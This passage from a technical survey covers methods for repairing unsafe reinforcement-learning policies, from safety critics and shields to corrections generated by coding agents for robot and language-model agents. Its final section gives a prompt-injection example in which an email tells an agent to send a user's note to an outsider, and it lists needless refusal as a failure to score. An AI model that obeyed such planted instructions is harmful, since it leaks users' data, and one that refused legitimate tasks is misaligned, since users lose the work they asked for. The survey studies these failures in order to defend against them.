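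These results depend on a known environment that always responds the same way to the same action. The program doesn't check whether a counterexample is real before splitting a cell, so it may do unnecessary training. The larger obstacle is the number of cells. With 20 intervals per dimension, two dimensions need 400 cells and four need 160,000. Ten dimensions would need about 10 trillion, and the observations of the simulated humanoid that almost never fell have 67 dimensions.

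## Repair with a learned estimate of safety

Dividing the state space into cells works only when there are few dimensions, and simulating every candidate policy takes too long when a repair involves thousands of them. Boetius and Leue propose training a second neural network, the safety critic, to predict how safe the rest of a run will be. Its predictions replace most of the simulation while the policy is being changed.

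### The lowest score ahead

The critic predicts a state's safety value, the lowest safety score from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t)=\min_{k\ge t} c(s_k)=\min\big(c(s_t),\,V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})\big)$$

Suppose a drone must stay at least 1 m from any wall, and its score is its distance from the nearest wall minus 1 m. One flight produces the scores 4, 2, 0.5, −1 and 3. The first four states have a safety value of −1, even though the drone starts far from any wall, and the last has a value of 3. The right-hand side of the formula lets the critic learn from single recorded steps, because the target for each state is the smaller of that state's score and the critic's prediction for the next state.

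If a repaired policy turns earlier and the scores become 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 3, the same starting state has a value of 0.5. A critic's accurate estimates for the old policy can therefore be inaccurate after the repair.

### Repairing the policy and the critic together

The algorithm alternates between the two networks:

1. Search for counterexamples to the current policy and add them to a list. Stop if there are none.
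2. Correct the critic until it gives every counterexample a negative value.
3. Update the policy to earn as much reward as possible while the critic predicts a safe run from every counterexample.
4. Simulate the new policy from the counterexamples. If any run is still unsafe, go back to step 2. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

Steps 2 and 3 are both constrained optimisation problems. With φ for the critic's parameters, θ for the policy's and Sᶜ for the list of counterexamples, they amount to:

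$$\min_{\phi}\; J_V(\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_\phi(s_0)<0\;\text{ for every } s_0\in S^c$$

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big(G(\tau(s_0,\pi_\theta))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_\phi^{\pi_\theta}(s_0)\ge 0\;\text{ for every } s_0\in S^c$$

J_V is the critic's prediction error on recorded runs, and G is the return, as before. The superscript in the second problem means that the critic's prediction should be for the policy being repaired.

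The earlier example, with 100 counterexamples and runs of 200 steps, needed 200 million simulated steps. If the critic replaces those simulations and ten rounds of step 4 are enough, the checks take 200,000 simulated steps.

The critic needs repair too because the policy update depends entirely on its predictions. If the critic gives a counterexample a value of 0.5 when the true value is −1, the constraint already holds, so step 3 need not change the policy. The optimiser may also move the policy towards behaviour that the critic wrongly predicts to be safe. Simulation in step 4 exposes such errors, and step 2 then corrects them.

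### How the loop can go round in circles

An agent might be able to leave a room by a left door, which leads to a hole, or a right door, which leads to a fire. The first policy goes left and fails. The critic learns that left is unsafe, so the next policy goes right and fails as well. If correcting the critic for the right door raises its safety estimate for the left one, the policy goes left again, and the loop never ends. Boetius and Leue propose keeping the earlier failures when correcting the critic, so that it continues to rate both doors unsafe and the policy has to find another way out.

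Keeping old counterexamples is harder here than in supervised repair. Both failures begin in the same room, so a label on the starting state doesn't show which door led to the failure. Once the policy finds a safe exit, the room's safety value is no longer negative, so the label is also wrong. The critic therefore has to retain information about which behaviour failed as well as where the run began.

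A tested method without a critic avoids this conflict by storing faults, which are decisions that can take away the agent's last chance to stay safe. Whether a decision is a fault doesn't depend on the current policy, so a stored fault never goes out of date. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues repaired policies made of many decision trees whose outputs are added together. After each search for faults, their program changes the trees' leaf values as little as needed to make the policy pick a different action at every fault found so far. If the new action is also a fault, a later round can find it and rule it out too.

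Cascioli and colleagues prove that with unlimited time and memory, the loop ends with a safe policy if there are finitely many states and a safe policy exists. On 13 planning and control tasks, with few exceptions, the loop made policies safer without reducing how often they reached the goal. However, finding faults can take exponential time, and the final attempt to prove safety often ran out of time. A critic, which is a learned estimate of safety, is meant to avoid this kind of computation.

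### Passing a gradient to the policy

In Boetius and Leue's formulation, the critic takes only the state as input. In step 3, the starting state is fixed, so the critic's output for it doesn't change when the policy's parameters θ change. The gradient of that output with respect to θ is therefore zero and can't be used to improve the policy.

One solution is to apply the critic to the next state, which does depend on the policy's action. The gradient then passes through the critic, one step of the environment and the policy:

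$$\nabla_\theta V_\phi(s_1)=\frac{\partial V_\phi}{\partial s_1}\,\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial a_0}\,\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s_0)}{\partial\theta}$$

This avoids the long product of derivatives that makes gradients through whole trajectories unstable, but it requires a differentiable model of the environment. Without one, the algorithm can try several actions in the simulator and raise the probability of those that lead to higher predicted values, but this again requires some simulation.

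A critic that takes both the state and the action as input predicts Q(s, a), the safety of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The gradient passes from this prediction through the action to the policy's parameters. If the prediction rises from −2 for no braking to 1 for full braking, updating the policy to increase it makes the policy brake harder.

Even then, a constraint on the starting state alone may be impossible to meet. If the car that brakes too late brakes for one step at 60 m and then follows its old policy, its impact speed falls only from 10 to 9 m/s. No first action alone makes the run safe, so the policy has to learn from the critic's predictions at many states along the way.

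The assumption that the environment always responds in the same way is another limit. Suppose 95% of runs from a state have a lowest score of 2 and the other 5% have a lowest score of −10. The average is 1.4, so a critic trained to predict the average would rate the state as safe. The tested methods described below predict the probability of failure instead.

### Critics that overestimate danger

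Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to err on the side of caution. It reads the state and the action and estimates the probability of a catastrophic failure, and it needs only a signal that says whether the agent has failed. Its training objective is:

$$\min_{Q}\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

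The last term is the ordinary prediction error, where y is the target computed from the next recorded step. The first term lowers the estimated risk of recorded actions and raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy is likely to choose. If the records mostly show a car braking at 40 m but the current policy would hold speed there, holding speed gets a higher risk estimate until there is evidence that it is safe.

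The method uses the critic both to choose actions and to update the policy. Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and redraws, up to 100 times, until the estimated risk is below a limit. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The policy update also penalises estimated risk and keeps each new policy close to the last one.

The limit tightens as failures become more common. In most experiments, the target was at most three failures per 100 runs. If one run in 100 has recently failed, the limit is (1 − 0.99) × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.0002. If more than three in 100 have failed, the limit is negative, so no action can meet it and the agent takes the least risky action it has drawn.

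Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, with four random seeds each. A point and a car had to avoid traps in separate tasks, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without pushing it out of bounds in another, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. Stricter safety targets led to fewer failures but slower learning.

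Failures still occurred when the target was zero, mostly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The failure rate typically fell below the target after about 500 runs of 500 steps each. A repair could start with a better critic, since the agent's earlier failures provide training data. In another test on the car task, starting with an extra 1,000 steps labelled safe or unsafe reduced failures considerably.

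Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability of failure after each update, but the bound is loose. With their settings, one of its terms is 1,400 times the largest change in expected risk that the new policy causes in any state. The bound is informative only if the critic overestimates risk enough to cancel this term, and they note that too much overestimation leaves the agent with no acceptable action.

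### A second policy that takes over

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, split the work between two policies. A task policy pursues the reward, and a recovery policy takes over whenever the critic considers the proposed action too risky. The critic first learns from recorded failures, then continues to learn while the agent acts. It estimates a discounted probability of failure:

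$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=F_t+(1-F_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

F is 1 in a failed state and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ_risk determines how long before a failure the critic's risk estimate can trigger recovery. On one navigation task it was 0.8, and the recovery policy took over when the estimated risk exceeded 0.3. A certain failure five steps ahead has a risk of 0.8⁵ = 0.33, which triggers recovery, but one six steps ahead has a risk of 0.26, which does not. With these settings, recovery for the braking car would be triggered only half a second before the crash. At 40 m, the last point where the car can still brake in time, the crash is 25 steps away and the estimated risk is only 0.004.

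A higher discount factor gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that setting it too high spreads the estimated risk so widely that safe and unsafe states become hard to distinguish. Boetius and Leue's safety value doesn't fade with distance from a failure, although distant failures may still be harder for a network to predict.

The tests covered six simulated tasks, including navigating mazes and lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, with ten random seeds each. The main measure was the ratio of successes to failures during training. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation, and about 3 times higher on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. Most of the competing methods used the same critic but trained a single policy for both reward and safety. Boetius and Leue's proposal is closer to these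 methods, so their lower scores are a reason for caution about it, although the agents in these tests were learning a task rather than being repaired.

One version of the recovery policy learned by following the critic's gradient with respect to the action, and the other used a learned model of the environment to plan actions with low estimated risk. Both did well on the navigation tasks. On the two block-lifting tasks, the gradient version did much worse than the planning version, possibly because planning is less affected by errors in the critic. A repair that relies on the critic's gradient could have the same weakness.

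Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was in control when each failure happened. In the simpler block-lifting task, it was in control for at least 95% of failures, so the critic had detected the danger, though perhaps too late. With a moving obstacle, the share was 55% for the gradient version and 27% for the planner. In the obstacle task on the real robot, the share was zero, so the critic had missed the danger in every failure.

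When the recovery policy replaces an action, the task policy is still trained as if its own proposed action had been executed. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the block-lifting task. With relabelling, however, the task policy learns that its risky action leads to a rescue rather than a crash, so it may remain unsafe on its own even though the combined agent becomes safer.

### Fine-tuning a trained policy

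*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to repair by starting with robot policies already trained on demonstrations. Further training improves such a policy, but the robot may break objects or push them out of reach while it explores. To prevent this, the method combines a recovery policy with a critic based on a world model, a network that predicts the next state and whether it is a failure. Before each action, the world model simulates the next few steps under the current task policy. If the predicted risk is too high, the recovery policy acts instead.

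The world model and the recovery policy stay frozen during fine-tuning. The critic still stays current as the policy changes, because the environment remains the same and the world model always uses the latest policy in its predictions. The world model can still be wrong in states that its training data didn't cover. To reduce this risk in simulation, Li and colleagues collected failures by adding noise to the trained policy's actions, since similar failures were likely during fine-tuning.

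On four simulated tasks, the method reduced the number of runs that ended in failure by 43.6% on average compared with fine-tuning without protection. The table shows the average number of failed runs in a million steps, and what happened when the researchers replaced one part of the method:

| Task | Full method | Critic from Recovery RL | Planner instead of recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
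| Hit a ball within bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Looking a few steps ahead worked better than predicting the risk directly, especially with a rolling ball. On the vase task, the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. Unlike in the earlier block-lifting experiment, the planner did worse here than the learned recovery policy, but this recovery policy had learned from 120 demonstrations of escaping danger.

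On a real robot arm, the method reduced failures by 73.1% over 50 training runs per task. All these counts come from training with the recovery policy active, so they don't measure how safe the fine-tuned task policy would be without it.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same policies with three standard methods that maximise reward under a safety constraint. On the first task, the resulting policies earned average returns between 95 and 421, compared with 4,594 for the full method. The researchers suspect that the constrained objectives pulled the policies away from what they had already learned. Joint repair also changes a trained policy through constrained optimisation, so it could damage ordinary performance in the same way.

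Another approach trains the policy to need fewer interventions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), a filter uses the critic to replace unsafe actions with safer ones. A penalty grows with the difference between the proposed and filtered actions, and the penalty's gradient passes through the filter to the policy. Training cycles through collecting runs, updating the critic and updating the policy, much like joint repair but without a list of counterexamples.

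A critic can also rate whole manoeuvres instead of single actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) does this in a simulated driving task, where the critic correctly rated manoeuvres that took the car past a school during school hours as high-risk. Over ten random seeds, the agents broke safety rules considerably less often than agents trained with the comparison methods. They learned from scratch, however, so the result is little evidence of whether the method can repair an agent that is already trained.

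*Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* is closer to the original proposal. The policy first learns to copy demonstrations. A repair step then uses recorded data, instead of long simulations, to change the policy's parameters and reduce the unsafe behaviour that learned models predict. This matters for devices such as robotic prostheses, where trial and error could injure the wearer.

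### No test of the joint algorithm so far

Boetius and Leue left experiments to future work, and two and a half years later nobody appears to have published an evaluation of their algorithm. Related methods can reduce failures by using critics, but none of them repairs a critic and a policy together from a growing list of counterexamples. It is therefore unknown how often the loop would finish, how many simulations it would save or how many new failures it would cause.

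A recent comparison of repair methods by Kresse and colleagues doesn't include a safety critic either. Their own method, ReachECO, calculates which states the agent can reach and works backwards from a failure until it finds a step where another action would have kept the agent safe. It also builds a set of states from which failure is unavoidable. This set does a similar job to a critic, but its entries are proven and stay valid when the policy changes. On a cruise-control task with a small range of starting states, building the set cut the average repair time from 163 to 29 seconds.

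With a wider range of starting states, Kresse and colleagues repaired all five controllers, proved that they would never hit the car ahead, and raised their average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. They also fine-tuned five ordinary neural networks with STLGym for another 200,000 steps, but none was safe in every simulated test, and some lost much of their reward. However, the cruise-control task has only two state variables, and ReachECO's search takes a lot of computation when it has to look many steps ahead. A learned critic would be most useful in tasks with many dimensions and long delays, but its predictions are also hardest to check in those tasks.

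## Teaching or enforcing the correct action

A safety critic can predict that an agent is heading for failure, but the agent still has to find a better action itself. Other methods supply the correct action, so repair becomes supervised training again, at least in the states where the agent failed. These methods differ mainly in where the correct action comes from.

### Safe behaviour found by search

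Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, get it from a search program. They tested their method on the video game Super Mario Bros. and on a small grid world with lava:

1. Search for one run that completes the level. Whenever an attempt loses a life, go back to an earlier point and try another action.
2. Record the points to which the search had to return. These *boundary states* are dangerous because some continuations fail, but the completed run shows a safe way through.
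3. Mutate and recombine successful action sequences for 50 generations of 100 sequences each, favouring high rewards and unvisited states. Keep the runs that complete the level.
4. Start the trained agent from each boundary state, replace 1% of its actions with random ones, and note where it fails.
5. Retrain the agent on the parts of the successful runs that lie near those failures, then return to step 4.

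The boundary states help with the earlier problem that some failures have no correct action. The search has already found a way to survive from every state in the test, so a failure there was almost certainly avoidable.

The agent estimates a value for each action. During retraining, an extra term in the loss pushes the value of the demonstrated action above the others, so the demonstration works as a label. To limit regressions, Tappler and colleagues first fill a buffer with the agent's own runs, then gradually raise the share of demonstrations in each batch from zero to one half.

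The repair was tested on one agent for each of two Mario levels, five times each, and compared with 15,000 more episodes of ordinary training. On Level 3, ordinary training did not make the agent safer. One round of repair removed nearly all failures in the safety tests, but the agent then failed at a point the tests didn't cover. A second round with demonstrations from that point raised the reward and kept test failures low.

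On Level 4, the first repair fixed most of the agent's test failures but caused failures in other tests, making the agent less safe overall. The second round fixed most of the new failures too. After it, only one test still failed, and it did so in three of the five repetitions.

In the grid world, repair lowered the share of failed tests to 0.62%, probably from 1.6%. The paper's text gives the share before repair as 16%, but its chart stays below 3%. A drop from 1.6% is still a clear improvement, while further ordinary training produced no improvement.

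### Changing the policy mainly where it fails

Searching over whole runs takes a lot of computation when actions are continuous. *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021) searches only over starting conditions, such as the speed of a lunar lander or the length of a pole. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results of earlier tests and uses it to choose the next test, favouring conditions where the predicted safety score is low or uncertain. After each failure, the program removes the surrounding region from the search to avoid finding the same failure again.

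To find better actions, they train a second policy, the sub-policy, from the states just before each violation. Its reward includes a penalty for breaking the safety requirement. The original policy then learns from the sub-policy's safe runs by maximising

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(r,\;\text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big)\big],\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_c(a|s)}$$

where π_c is the sub-policy and "clip" limits r to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. This is PPO's usual objective with two changes. PPO normally multiplies r by the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta set it to 1, because they want the policy to adopt all of these actions. They also put the sub-policy in the denominator, where PPO has an earlier version of the policy itself.

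Suppose the braking car's policy brakes at 40 m with probability 0.1 and the sub-policy does so with probability 0.8. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.125, and training raises it until it reaches 1 + ε. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the ratio reaches 1.2 when the policy's braking probability is 0.96.

In ordinary PPO, clipping discourages large departures from the previous policy, but after the second change it only determines how closely the policy approaches the sub-policy. Nothing in the formula preserves the agent's behaviour in other states, so the repair stays local because it uses only states from failing runs and few updates.

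Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta tested the method on four simulated tasks. The table shows the failures they found with up to 200 tests per policy:

| Task | Original policy (average) | Sub-policy | New policy trained on ordinary runs and failures | Repaired policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 174 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 80 | 102 | 0 | 89 or 0 |
| Walking on two legs | 41 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
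| Landing on the moon | 41 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

For the pendulum, the paper's table lists 89 failures after repair, but its text states that no repaired policy failed. The sub-policy performed the whole task poorly, especially for the walker, because it had trained only on failures. Its actions are useful near those failures, but it would be a bad replacement for the original policy.

Repairing the walker took 2.8 million training steps for the sub-policy and 20,000 for the update, compared with 8 million to train a new policy. However, the search needs a safety score that varies smoothly with the run, and not every requirement was really about safety. For example, the pendulum had to earn a total reward above −300.

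### Repairing several agents at once

*Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey, 2023) extends this method to cooperating agents that share a network. Here, correcting one agent's action can cause a different failure. In the paper's grid example, an agent is about to step onto a burning cell. If it moves up instead, it collides with a second agent, so the right correction is to wait one turn and then move up.

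The sub-policy's reward therefore includes a penalty for every requirement that any agent breaks. The method also estimates the advantage of the sub-policy's actions and updates the network only when the estimate is positive, so it no longer treats all of those actions as equally good.

In some failures, the agents cannot reach the goal safely but could avoid harm by giving up on it. A second stage of training starts from the state just before the violation and rewards the agents only for staying safe. In one task, two walking robots carrying a package learned to stand still and balance it.

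| Task | Failures found | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots carrying a package | 156 | 8 | 0 |
| Three cars driving in a line | 96 | 5 | 0 |
| One robot with separately controlled legs | 185 | 32 | 10 |

The last ten runs began in states that already broke the requirement, so no policy could have fixed them. Another 200 tests of the package-carrying robots found no new failures.

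The paper also derives how large the penalty must be for training to move steadily towards safety. If an unsafe step earns a reward r at time t and its safety score is φ, the penalty's weight must exceed r/(t − φ). For a reward of 10 at step 2 with a score of −0.5, the weight must exceed 4. The penalty for an unsafe step is then always larger than the reward, but a neural network trained on a limited number of runs may still not learn to avoid every such step.

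### A verifier as the teacher

A verifier can replace the sampled tests. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification* (Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues, 2026) gives a verifier the role that a human expert has in imitation learning. When the verifier finds a counterexample to the current policy, the training loop uses it as corrective feedback. The method was tested on Frozen Lake, where an agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole, and on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Success rates rose substantially, and training needed up to 70% fewer episodes.

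These agents were still learning their tasks, so the experiment shows that verification can speed up safe training, but not that it can repair a finished policy without regressions. Both environments are also small grids with simple rules, which makes verification much easier.

*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2025) uses a monitor to find violations while the system runs. Each policy comes with a *certificate*, a second learned function meant to prove the policy safe, and the method uses the violations to repair both the policy and the certificate.

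### Blocking unsafe actions at run time

A *shield* leaves the policy as it is and checks each action before the agent carries it out. If the action is unsafe, the shield replaces it. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, describe a shield that uses a model of the environment to look T steps ahead:

1. Simulate the policy for T steps. If the run is safe, carry out the policy's action.
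2. Otherwise, look for any safe sequence of T actions that begins with the policy's action. If there is one, carry out the policy's action anyway.
3. If there is none, look for a safe sequence with a different first action, and carry out that action instead.

If step 3 also fails, the model predicts that a violation is unavoidable. The shield then has up to T steps to warn an operator or trigger an emergency measure.

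For the braking car, the shield lets the policy hold its speed at 42 m, because the car can still stop if it brakes at 40 m. At 40 m, the shield replaces "hold" with "brake". The policy would still choose "hold" at the next step, so the shield overrides six decisions in a row, until the car is less than 30 m from the wall and the policy brakes by itself.

The shield has to look 40 steps ahead because the car needs that long to stop. If it looked only one second ahead, it would let the car hold its speed 40 m from the wall, since the car can't reach the wall in that time.

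The shield's model must also be accurate or cautious. If the brakes slow the car at only 4.5 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² in the model, the car needs 44 m to stop, and a shield that starts braking 40 m from the wall lets it hit the wall at about 6 m/s. A cautious model that assumes 4 m/s² would make the car start braking at 50 m, which is safe but earlier than necessary.

All of this takes time at every step. If the policy network needs one millisecond to choose an action, simulating 40 steps uses 40 of the 100 milliseconds between the car's decisions. The two searches for a safe sequence take more time, since each is an optimisation problem. Zhou and colleagues' solver treats the safety requirement as a large penalty, so the action it returns may only be the least unsafe one it found. Gangopadhyay and colleagues add that shields take engineering expertise to build and that switching causes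 delays.

Shields can also make an agent behave awkwardly. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a policy steers a car towards the edge of its lane, the safety controller steers it back, and the car weaves along the road.

When no model is available, one can be learned. *MORTAR* (2024) trains a network to predict how safe a proposed action is, then uses those predictions to search for a better one. This works even when the controller's weights are inaccessible, but the protection is limited by the accuracy of the predictions, as it is for the recovery policies described earlier.

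### Training on the shield's corrections

Each time the shield intervenes, it provides a state where the policy was wrong and a safe action for that state. Zhou and colleagues use these pairs to repair the policy. In the simple version of their method, they run the policy with the shield on, add all the states and actions to a dataset, and train the policy to copy them. They repeat this until the shield no longer has to intervene. This closely resembles DAgger, with the shield as the expert.

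The drawback is that the shield does not take the task into account. It returns any safe action, however slow or wasteful, and the policy learns to copy it. Zhou and colleagues derive an upper bound on the performance lost to the overrides themselves, which contains a term that grows with the square of the run's length. For runs of 100 steps, if 1% of them have three or more overrides and the rest have none, the bound allows an average loss of 51 out of a possible 100. A simpler argument limits the average loss to about 1, because runs without an override are unchanged and the other 1% can lose at most about 100 each. A policy trained on the overrides can lose more than this, because training may also change its actions in runs that were already safe.

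Their second version therefore keeps the policy close to the original, π with parameters θ₀:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\lVert\pi_\theta(s)-\pi_{\theta_0}(s)\rVert^2\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{the shield never overriding }\pi_\theta$$

The objective concerns the policy's parameters, whereas the safety requirement concerns the states it reaches. To connect the two, the method adjusts recorded runs and then trains on them:

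1. Use the simple version to obtain a safe policy, and record its runs.
2. Shift the states and actions in each run slightly so that the actions come closer to what the original policy would do. Use the model to keep the run physically possible and safe.
3. Train the policy on the adjusted runs, and use the simple version again to remove any remaining overrides.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the policy stops getting closer to the original.

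Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on a car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The original policy reached the top in 83.8 steps on average but always arrived too fast. The simple repair took 89.3 steps and the second version took 84.9, so staying close to the original policy avoided about four fifths of the extra steps. The shield never intervened during the second policy's runs. The method also worked in a driving simulator with a simplified model of the car's motion.

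The evidence for safety is statistical. Each round used 20 runs, and 20 runs without an override are compatible with overrides in up to about 14% of future runs. Leaving the shield on after the repair covers the remaining cases, and it should then act much less often.

### Robots that generate their own corrections

Three robot systems from autumn 2026 repair policies using corrections from other AI models. The policies are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. All three systems start from the states in which the policy fails and test the repaired policy without any help.

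In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement*, Rui, Wang and colleagues (2026) first use human demonstrations to teach real robots short skills, such as picking up an object or closing a drawer. While the policy attempts a longer task, a failure detector scores the current image together with the next 16 planned actions. If the score is low, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chooses a skill, which takes over from the policy. Gemini then checks whether the skill solved the problem before the policy resumes. A skill gets up to three retries.

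The policy trains only on the segments in which a skill was in control, and only if the robot then completed the task. Training on the rest of the run would teach the policy to repeat the mistakes that made the correction necessary. As in DAgger, the corrections start from states that the policy itself reached.

In *Agentic-Teacher*, Teng, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a coding agent in simulation. The agent studies a failed run, picks a moment at or before the mistake, and writes a program to complete the task from there, revising it and trying again if it fails. The training data also includes the policy's own actions from before the correction. This contradicts Rui and colleagues' choice less than it seems to, because those actions should end before the mistake. But if the coding agent picks the wrong moment, the policy may still learn from its own error.

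*RoboCoEvo* groups similar failures and has a coding agent write one detector and one recovery program for each group. A recovery program must succeed from at least 70% of a separate set of failure states before the system uses it. The system also generates corrections from states before the failure, so the policy learns to avoid the failure as well as recover from it.

The table shows how often the policies completed their tasks. The last two systems both used the RoboCasa kitchen simulator, but with different tasks and starting policies.

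| Source | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rui and colleagues | Put tape in a drawer (real robot) | 0% | 60% |
| Rui and colleagues | Wipe a bowl with a sponge (real robot) | 45% | 100% |
| Teng and colleagues | LIBERO-10 | 79.4% | 87.8% |
| Teng and colleagues | MetaWorld-10 | 80.4% | 90.6% |
| Teng and colleagues | RoboCasa, 3 tasks | 0% | 30.0% |
| *RoboCoEvo* | BEHAVIOR-1K, 6 household tasks | 23% | 34% |
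| *RoboCoEvo* | RoboTwin, 50 two-armed tasks | 79% | 93% |
| *RoboCoEvo* | RoboCasa, 10 tasks | 79% | 91% |

Corrections at the point of failure helped more than additional ordinary data. On the drawer task, success reached 60% with the skill-based corrections and 50% with an equal duration of new human demonstrations. On a coffee-making task, the robot completed an average of 71% of the task with corrections and 46% with extra demonstrations. These figures are the best of the last three test rounds, from a single training run per task, so they somewhat overstate performance. Teng and colleagues compared their method with training only on the policy's own successful runs, which raised success on LIBERO-10 to just 81.4%.

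A correction that works can still be bad training data. When Teng and colleagues trained a policy directly on their programs' successful runs, it succeeded in 0% of tests. The runs were so smooth and similar that the policy probably never learned to handle its own small errors. Adding noise to the movements raised success to 81%, removing frames in which the robot hardly moved raised it to 89%, and dropping runs that the original model scored as unusual raised it to 95%.

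Corrections also need to be consistent. On a task of picking up rubbish, *RoboCoEvo*'s starting policy succeeded in 43% of tests. Success fell to 20% when a separate agent corrected each failure in its own way. A robot with an arm, a moving trunk and a mobile base can reach the same object in many ways, so the corrections contradicted one another. Using one recovery program per group of failures raised success to 50%, and adding practice from slightly altered failure states raised it to 58%.

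The programs also went out of date. After the first round of training, the old detectors correctly classified 54 to 72% of the new policy's failed runs, compared with at least 94% of the original policy's. The old programs handled fewer than half of the new failure states, but 71 to 83% after the agent revised them. AeroRSI's stored repairs similarly became less useful for training.

Most of these failures are missed grasps, dropped objects and unfinished tasks, not safety violations. A few would matter for safety, such as hitting the rim of a basket, which fell from 4% to 0% of runs on one of Teng and colleagues' tasks. But a higher success rate doesn't show that the remaining failures are harmless, and the average can rise while success on individual tasks falls. In *RoboCoEvo*'s second round, average success on BEHAVIOR-1K rose from 29% to 34%, while success at setting mousetraps fell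 from 25% to 18%.

### What each method needs and guarantees

| Method | What it needs | How it limits regressions | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for safe runs | A simulator that can replay actions | Mixes in the agent's own runs | Nothing beyond the tests |
| Local changes with a sub-policy | A simulator and a smooth safety score | Trains only on failing runs, with few updates | Nothing beyond the tests |
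| Verifier as teacher | A policy and environment small enough to verify | Little to protect, as the agent is still learning | A proof, if a complete verifier finds no counterexample |
| Shield | A model of the environment and enough time at each step | Leaves the policy unchanged | Safety, if the model is right and the search finds a safe action |
| Training on a shield's corrections | A shield and access to the policy's weights | Stays close to the original actions | Nothing beyond the tests, unless the shield stays on |
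| Skill-based corrections | Human demonstrations of each skill and a failure detector | Keeps the original demonstrations in the data | Nothing beyond the tests |
| Corrections from coding agents | A simulator that can restore failure states, and a test for success | Mixes in successful runs or original demonstrations | Nothing beyond the tests |

Including old data in retraining is the most common protection against regressions, but it didn't prevent new failures on Mario's Level 4 or in the mousetrap task. Only the shield avoids regressions in the policy entirely, because it doesn't retrain anything, though its overrides can still make the agent slower or clumsier.

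The methods with the strongest guarantees also need the most knowledge of the environment. An engineer can model how a car brakes in one line, but modeling how a wet sponge deforms in a gripper is much harder. This is partly why the robot systems learn from attempted corrections instead.

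## Repairing language-model agents from their own failures

A language-model agent reads a request, then calls tools such as an email program and reads their output until it gives an answer. Its actions are pieces of text. Developers often train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, but the agents start with far more knowledge than a simulated robot because the model has already learned from a huge fixed body of text. Stored examples of good behaviour are also plentiful, since one public collection holds over 1.5 million recorded runs of agents using tools and a stronger model can produce more.

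The difficulties from the earlier sections also arise with language-model agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a flight's arrival time from an email into a travel note, but an outsider has put an instruction in the email to send the note to an unfamiliar address. If the agent obeys, a program can detect that the note was sent, but it can't show what the agent should have done instead. The agent's tool calls also determine what it reads next, so its data depend on its policy. Refusing the whole task would prevent the leak, but the user wouldn't get the travel note.

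### Corrections that the model proposes itself

Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, let the failing model write its own corrections. Their method, FATE, relies on a program that they call a verifier. It scores one run at a time and proves nothing about other runs, so "checker" is a better name for it here. The method works as follows:

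1. Run the current model on a set of development tasks. The checker gives each run four scores from 0 to 1, for security, completing the legitimate task, not refusing needlessly, and using tools properly. Keep the runs that fall short on at least one.
2. Show the same model the task, its failed run and the checker's feedback, and have it write eight corrected runs.
3. Reset the tools to their starting state, carry out each corrected run and score it with the same checker.
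4. Discard corrections that score below set limits for task completion, refusal or tool use. Then discard any correction if another one is at least as good on every score and better on one. Use a combined score to choose among the rest.
5. Train the model to reproduce the chosen corrections, 2,048 per round. Then have it write eight new corrections for each failure, and use reinforcement learning to favour those that score above the average of the eight.
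6. Return to step 1 with the new model, whose failures will be different.

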